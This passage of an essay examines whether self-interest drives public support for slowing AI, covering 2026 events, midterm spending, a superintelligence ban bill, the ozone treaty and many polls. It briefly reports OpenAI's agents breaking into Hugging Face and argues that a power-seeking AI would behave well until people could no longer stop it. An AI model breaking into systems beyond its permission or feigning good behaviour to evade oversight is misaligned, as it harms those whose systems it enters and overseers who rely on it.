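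In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees across the industry asked for tools to slow AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, that public attention to AI risk surged after his resignation. Members of Congress proposed a bill to ban superintelligence that same month. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

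MacAskill was therefore right about attention. The first people to act were insiders, who already understood the danger and did not have to spend hours reading about it. Their warnings then reached everyone else without any effort on their part. It is hard to say how much of the reaction came from the accident, because the resignations, the chief executives' calls for slower progress and an election campaign all came within a few weeks of one another.

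Public attention has so far produced few binding rules. But Congress had only four months between the disclosure and the end of November, which is a short time for it to act, and the break-in killed nobody, so a worse accident might have a much larger effect. Public attention usually fades within months, while the companies will still be lobbying next year, so legislators who want to use the next accident need to have a bill ready before it happens.

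People who wait for a small disaster before acting might not see one before a large one. A capable AI system that sought power would have good reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Warnings are most likely to come from clumsy systems, and they could become rarer as the danger grows.

### Money and votes in the midterms

If organised money always beat a diffuse public, the AI industry should have done well in the elections of November 2026. It had an early success in June, when Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature, lost a Democratic primary there. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two largest AI super PAC networks spent $21.3 million for or against him. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

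By the autumn the industry's groups were more cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes this change in tactics to a backlash in both parties.

In the races they did enter, most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and reports that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. A later post-mortem, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), points out that the two industries went undefeated only in races their candidates were always going to win. Two groups that campaign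 against the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted eleven candidates between them, and Gage records that all eleven lost.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. A group can also get a perfect record by targeting candidates who are already likely to lose, just as the industry kept its own record respectable by backing safe ones. White's figures also include a lot of cryptocurrency money unrelated to AI.

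The spending totals are harder to reconcile with a simple reading of Olson. By Gage's count, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. But super PACs can run on a few very large donations, and a rich donor who cares about strangers can fund a campaign alone, so the totals do not show that millions of ordinary people overcame the temptation to let others pay. Concern for others had more effect here than Olson expected, but the effect came from a small number of people.

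Local votes on data centres are better evidence about the public. Gage reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states went against the industry. A question about one data centre is easy to understand, stands alone on the ballot and takes no extra effort to answer. Under those conditions, a diffuse majority beat a rich industry almost every time. But data centres also affect their neighbours' electricity bills, water and scenery. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape key races, but that anger is different from fear of losing control to AI.

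Olson expected business to lose some fights of this kind. He wrote that a single industry is powerful on matters that concern only itself, because it is normally the only organised force involved. It has less advantage on a question that divides the whole country, because it must then oppose organised labour and other large groups. AI became such a question in 2026. Once Congress starts to write the details of a law, such as which models need a licence and who may inspect them, fewer organised groups may take part, and the industry may recover its advantage.

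### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most direct attempt so far to address fear of AI takeover through American law. According to the sponsors' summary, the act would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved.

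Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to become law, because the Republican Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules and the president had resisted calls for more oversight. By early December it had not become law, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a similar bill they would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

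The bill's failure should not be blamed entirely on a collective action problem. The ban covers any AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some systems already on sale arguably do. A voter who fears a takeover could reasonably oppose a law that might take away the chatbot she uses at work, or that would delay new medicines for years. In that case premise 3 would fail, rather than premise 5, because she would have to give up too much. A bill that only required inspections would be a clearer test of premise 5. Casar seems to have moved toward a narrower law. In November, according to the magazine *Reason*, he called a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

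### How the ozone layer won

Diffuse interests do sometimes prevail. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Each person faced a small extra risk, while a few chemical companies earned a lot from the gases. Yet governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production. Every country has since joined, and production has almost stopped.

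Very little of this required selfish people to make sacrifices for one another. Many Americans gave up CFC sprays in the 1970s, before the government banned most of them in 1978, but switching to a pump or a roll-on deodorant cost them almost nothing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and newspapers could print a picture of it. That was the kind of warning shot MacAskill has in mind, but it came eleven years after the chemists' paper. Governments also signed the treaty before scientists had established what caused the hole.

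The bargaining also involved few parties. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that Americans would gain far more than they paid if the United States cut its CFCs, even if no other country did. The United States was therefore like the member of Olson's small group who benefits enough to pay for the whole effort. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition in 1986. It could expect to sell the substitutes, and it preferred an international rule to an American one that spared its foreign rivals. The treaty then gave other countries separate reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with those that stayed out and, from 1990, paid poorer countries to switch.

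Some of this could work for AI. A few companies build the most powerful systems and a few others make the chips, so governments would have a manageable number of firms to watch, and they could refuse to sell chips to countries that rejected a treaty. But the United States cannot protect its citizens from a Chinese or a British superintelligence by giving up its own. A long halt would also require AI companies to give up their most valuable product. DuPont had new refrigerants to sell instead, but AI companies do not yet have a substitute that would earn them as much as they hope to earn from superintelligence. Inspections do not require a substitute, because a company can live with them if its rivals must accept them too.

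## What surveys show, and whether self-interest explains it

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly and stay under human control. Fear for their own lives could explain this, but so could concern for other people, distrust of AI companies or loyalty to a party. Pollsters rarely ask people why they hold these views, so most of the evidence about motives comes from experiments and from comparing groups with different stakes.

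### The polls of autumn 2026

Between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly under half said so about competing with China. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than using volunteers, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

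In an online survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, the firm Public First asked directly about extinction on behalf of the news site Politico. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Given a choice between pausing AI to reduce the risks and continuing for the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. The survey took place within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower progress, so some of this alarm may have been temporary.

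CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted development to slow down rather than stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

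Support for a halt therefore depends a lot on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Some of them would probably have chosen a slowdown if the pollster had offered one. Quinnipiac's 30% is a better guide to how many Americans prefer a halt to milder measures, and its combined 77% is a better guide to how many want some restraint. The gap between the two is roughly what we would expect from premise 3, since a slowdown asks people to give up less than a halt does.

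Other changes in wording can matter less. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave 1,000 people one of three questions about a six-month pause on some AI development. The plain version got 57% support. A version that mentioned an open letter from technology leaders got 61%, and one that added the critics' arguments got 60%. With only about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. But the version with the open letter had received 69% support earlier that month, when it was asked soon after the letter came out and followed different questions. News and question order may have affected people's answers more than the arguments did.

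### Fear of people and fear of machines

Most people worry more about what other people will do with AI than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. YouGov (2026) found a similar order in the spring, when it asked 1,099 adult citizens about many possible results of AI:

| Possible result | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
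|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 75% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 46% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Many more people were very concerned about losing human oversight than about extinction, but they may not have had an AI takeover in mind. A woman whose insurer uses software to reject her claim, for example, could fear a further loss of human oversight without imagining that AI systems might seize power.

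This order is hard to explain as a careful selfish calculation. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of losing her job, and expected that to reduce her lifetime income by $200,000, would have an expected loss of $40,000. At $10 million per statistical life, a 0.4% risk of death is equally bad, so she should fear AI takeover more than unemployment if she thinks it has more than a 0.4% chance of killing her. Most people in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, which surely means more than 0.4%. Either they expect extinction to come after their own deaths, or they do not weigh dangers this way.

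Distrust of elites may also affect which measures people support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards. The poll does not show that respondents would support a single national AI project, which would leave them dependent on a different elite.

### What has changed since 2023

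YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Combining those who are very and somewhat concerned gives this series:

| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% |

The figures come from YouGov's own reports, including YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2025), except those for December 2024, which MarketingProfs reported. Concern fell after the burst of attention that followed ChatGPT's release, then recovered. By spring 2026 it was no higher than three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable.

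Quinnipiac's 73% in September isn't directly comparable with YouGov's earlier 45%, because the questions differ. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could potentially threaten human survival, while YouGov asked whether it will end the human race. A person can be concerned about a potential threat and still expect humanity to survive it. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did. Some of the difference probably reflects the events of the summer, but we can't tell how much from these two polls.

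Other answers suggest that many people will say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster mentions. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. The figure was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change, which put AI fifth of the nine threats. When an earlier question asked about human extinction without naming a cause, only 43% were concerned, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. Changes in such answers over time are more informative than the percentages in any one poll.

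Broader unease about AI has levelled off since 2023. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

### Few voters put AI first

Concern about extinction does little to make AI a priority for voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, and about 2% expected it and did. Roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction therefore named AI, hardly more than the share among other voters.

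A collective action problem cannot explain this, because naming AI in a survey takes no effort. A more plausible explanation is that many people who say extinction is likely do not expect it soon. Self-interest gives people no reason to act on a danger that is centuries away. The question gave no date, and Politico's poll also asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity. When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 51% thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten.

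People may also leave AI off the list because they see nothing to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. One respondent, a truck driver who feared for his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The events of July and September may have made AI a higher priority since Jain's poll. Jain compares AI with abortion, on which he thinks opinion shifted sharply once the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

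### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and in the median country 34% of people were more concerned than excited. About half of people in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece felt this way, compared with 16% in South Korea. Worry has since grown in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

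In 2019, Gallup asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next twenty years. Chinese respondents were much more hopeful than those in North America or Latin America. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) reports that 59% of Chinese respondents expected AI to mostly help and 9% expected it to mostly harm. In North America 47% expected mostly harm, as did 49% in Latin America.

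National income does not explain this pattern. Brazil is much poorer than South Korea and its people are much more worried, but China was poorer than the United States and its people were far less worried. Neither survey asked about takeover. The Chinese answers also date from before ChatGPT, and people in China may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. Still, there may be less public pressure in China than in the United States for an agreement between the two governments to slow AI development. A takeover would be as deadly for Chinese families as for American ones, so any difference in opinion must come from what people believe about AI or hope to get from it.

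### Young and old

If people judged AI by their own prospects, as in Bostrom's model, the old should want it sooner than the young do, and the young should be more afraid of extinction. The evidence is mixed on extinction and mostly goes the other way on speed:

| Question | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, April 2023 | 60% | 30% |
| Same question, April 2026 | 43% | 44% |
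| More concerned than excited about AI, 2021 | 31% | 43% |
| Same question, June 2026 | 55% | 59% |
| Companies should take AI slowly, May 2025 | 74% | 91% |

The first two rows are from YouGov, and the next two are from Pew, as reported by McClain and Park. The last row compares Generation Z with Baby Boomers and is from an Axios Harris poll reported in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). A year later, in a poll for the *Economist*, 79% of people over 65 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 71% of all adults, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC poll is an exception, since people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

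Older people do not seem to expect AI to save their lives. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, only 3% of those over 65 thought AI's effects on their own lives would be very positive, compared with 17% of those under 30. If older people had accepted Bostrom's argument, they should be the more optimistic group. They may still be self-interested, but they are not counting on 1,400 extra years of life. Some may also want AI to develop slowly for their grandchildren's sake, and others may dislike unfamiliar technology.

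In 2023, young people were twice as worried about extinction as old people, which fits self-interest well. By 2026 the gap had vanished, though people's remaining lifespans had changed by at most a few years. The age groups in the 2026 poll were small, with margins of error of roughly seven to nine points, but sampling error is unlikely to hide a 30-point gap. Something other than the years of life at stake must have produced the gap in 2023, or must have since hidden the effect of having more years to lose.

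General unease about AI has risen fastest among young adults in recent years, and worry about jobs is a likelier reason than fear of takeover. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of this age group think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. But most young people did not say AI had already hurt them. In a January poll for Fox News (2026), 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally, and 28% said it had harmed them.

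### Income and health

Poor people have more to gain from superintelligence, but only if they share in the benefits, and their survey answers suggest that they don't expect to. In YouGov's April 2026 tables, 25% of people with family incomes below $50,000 thought AI would have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 44% of those with incomes above $100,000. The poorer group was also slightly more concerned about human extinction, at 49% to 43%. A year earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) also found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit.

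This income gap is the best evidence in the polls that expected gains and losses affect people's views, but it is only a correlation. Richer people are more likely to have degrees and office jobs in which a chatbot is useful, and poorer people may be pessimistic about many things besides AI. The gap is much larger for AI's everyday effects than for extinction, so income seems to matter most where people's stakes differ.

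The prediction about sick people remains untested. YouGov breaks down its answers by traits such as age and income, but not by health. Only 8% of its respondents, fewer than 90 people, said they were permanently disabled, so even if YouGov reported their answers separately, the margin of error would be about 13 points. A larger survey could ask people with cancer or heart failure whether they would prefer AI to move faster. That would test Bostrom's argument better than comparing age groups, because many healthy 70-year-olds do not think of themselves as dying.

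### Party

Differences by party and ideology are much harder to explain by self-interest. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. An AI that killed everyone would kill liberals and conservatives alike, so a difference in stakes cannot explain the gap.

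People probably take their views of AI partly from politicians and commentators they trust. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, while Senator Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has repeated them. Someone who can't judge the danger herself can sensibly save time by adopting a trusted person's opinion, as Downs would have predicted. She may then be acting in what she believes is her own interest, but she got that belief from her political side and might change it if her party's leaders changed theirs.

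Despite the partisan divide, most voters on both sides see a risk from AI. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and almost equal shares of the two groups were nearly certain of it. They differed more over the response, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supporting a pause. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

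### Workers whose jobs are at risk

Job loss is a better test of self-interest than AI takeover, because some workers are in much more danger of it than others. Gallego, Kuo, Manzano and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed workers in Spain. Those in occupations more vulnerable to automation had more negative views of new technology, which is consistent with self-interest. But they were not noticeably more supportive of redistribution or of compensation for people who lose their jobs. Workers who worried about losing their jobs to technology preferred policies to slow technological change.

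Baobao Zhang (2022) ran three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines*. Zhang told some randomly chosen American workers how automation had affected or would affect employment. The information persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs, but had no detectable effect on their views about welfare, immigration or trade. This is compatible with the Spanish result, because Zhang's workers were mostly judging policies that would reduce the harm to workers or that dealt with something else, rather than policies to slow automation.

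Americans have also become more worried about AI's effect on society without becoming much more worried about their own work. In July 2023, 35% of workers told YouGov they were concerned about losing their jobs, hours or pay to AI, and in April 2026 the figure was 36%. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% to 47%. By April 2026, 75% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated, about twice the share of workers concerned about their own jobs, hours or pay.

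People generally think AI is more dangerous to others than to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% called generative AI very risky for society, but only 23% called it very risky for themselves. This difference is reasonable for job losses or deepfakes, which hurt some people more than others, but not for extinction, which would kill everyone. Anyone who thinks about AI takeover in the same way will therefore underestimate their personal stake.

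### What political psychologists have found

Political psychologists have long doubted that self-interest shapes opinion much. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the evidence in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991) and found that self-interest usually had weak effects. In one of the best-known cases, white parents whose children might be bused to racially mixed schools were hardly more opposed to busing than other white people. Americans with relatives or friends serving in Vietnam held much the same views of the war as other Americans. Party, ideology and racial attitudes were generally better predictors of opinion.

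The exceptions are cases where people can see a clear and substantial gain or loss. Smokers strongly opposed cigarette taxes, for example, and California homeowners were especially keen to cut property taxes. A cigarette tax is an exact amount that smokers pay the next time they buy a packet. They could lose everything in an AI takeover, but the danger is uncertain and has no known date. By Sears and Funk's reasoning, people tend not to act on a stake like this.

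Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban challenged this view in *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014). They argue that researchers define self-interest too narrowly, as short-term financial gain, and leave out family, friends and social standing. They also object to the usual method of holding party and ideology constant. Suppose translators join a party because it promises to restrict AI. A researcher who compares them only with other members of that party will find them no more hostile to AI, even though self-interest led them to join. Weeden and Kurzban find much larger effects of self-interest when they do not hold party and ideology constant.

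Their criticism is persuasive for issues on which people's circumstances came before their politics. It is less persuasive for liberals' and conservatives' views on AI extinction, because most of them became liberal or conservative long before AI was a political issue. The critics' broader definition of self-interest helps MacAskill's argument, because he counts the danger to people's families as part of their motive.

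Researchers usually detect self-interest by comparing people who have a lot at stake with people who have little, but this method is also hard to apply to AI takeover. If a takeover would kill nearly everyone, self-interest should make all groups more opposed to it by about the same amount, so the comparison would not detect it. The similar answers of men and women, or of young and old people in 2026, are therefore compatible with either strong self-interest or none.

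In December 1969 the American government drew birthdays at random to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for Vietnam, which made it possible to test whether self-interest changes political views. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* (2011) compared men whose birthdays came up early with men who were almost safe. Those in more danger became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic, and some of the effects lasted for decades. The risk of death can therefore change people's politics a great deal. But each of these men knew roughly when he might be called, and people have no comparable information about their own risk from AI takeover.

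### Experiments on existential risk

Experimenters can vary what people read about the risks of AI takeover, though not the risks themselves. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about present harms. People in every group still worried more about the present harms.

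This result is encouraging for campaigners who fear that talk of extinction will distract people from all other concerns. It also suggests that many people have not settled their views, since a few headlines can change them. But a change in concern just after reading a headline may fade within days, and the experiment was not designed to separate selfish worry from worry about humanity.

A better test of motives would give everyone the same estimate of the risk and vary only who would suffer. Some participants could read that AI takeover would probably kill them and their children, and others that it would probably happen a century from now. If support for a costly delay was much higher in the first group, self-interest broadly defined would be the likely reason. If support was about the same, concern for humanity would seem to be the main motive. Zhang varied information about jobs, and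 Hoes and Gilardi varied the type of risk, so neither study tests this.

### What people would give up

People can say they are concerned about AI, or ask the government to make it safe, without giving anything up. Some pollsters mention a drawback of safety measures. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed AI down, and 9% were opposed. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that supports AI regulation, reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative they were offered.

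Many of these people would not see slower AI as a sacrifice. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and a person who expects that has no selfish reason to mind a delay. Their answers support premise 3 in one sense, because prevention is obviously worth having if they think they give up nothing for it. But the answers are little evidence of whether they would still support prevention if they thought AI might cure their mother's dementia. Politico came closer to testing that by mentioning "significant benefits", and got a much more even result than Quinnipiac or Fox News.

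Support may also weaken when people consider what a rule would forbid. In the poll Jain describes, voters opposed automation bans for most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already use AI most, which again suggests that people respond more to losses they can see than to ones they have only heard about.

A pollster could measure directly what people would sacrifice by asking whether they would pay $100 a year in extra tax for AI safety, or accept a five-year delay in new cancer treatments to halve the risk of extinction. Randomly varying the tax and the length of the delay would show how large a sacrifice people would accept. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, a selfish person should pay the $100 to cut their yearly risk of death by one in 100,000. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would reveal more about self-interest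 than another question about whether AI is moving too fast.
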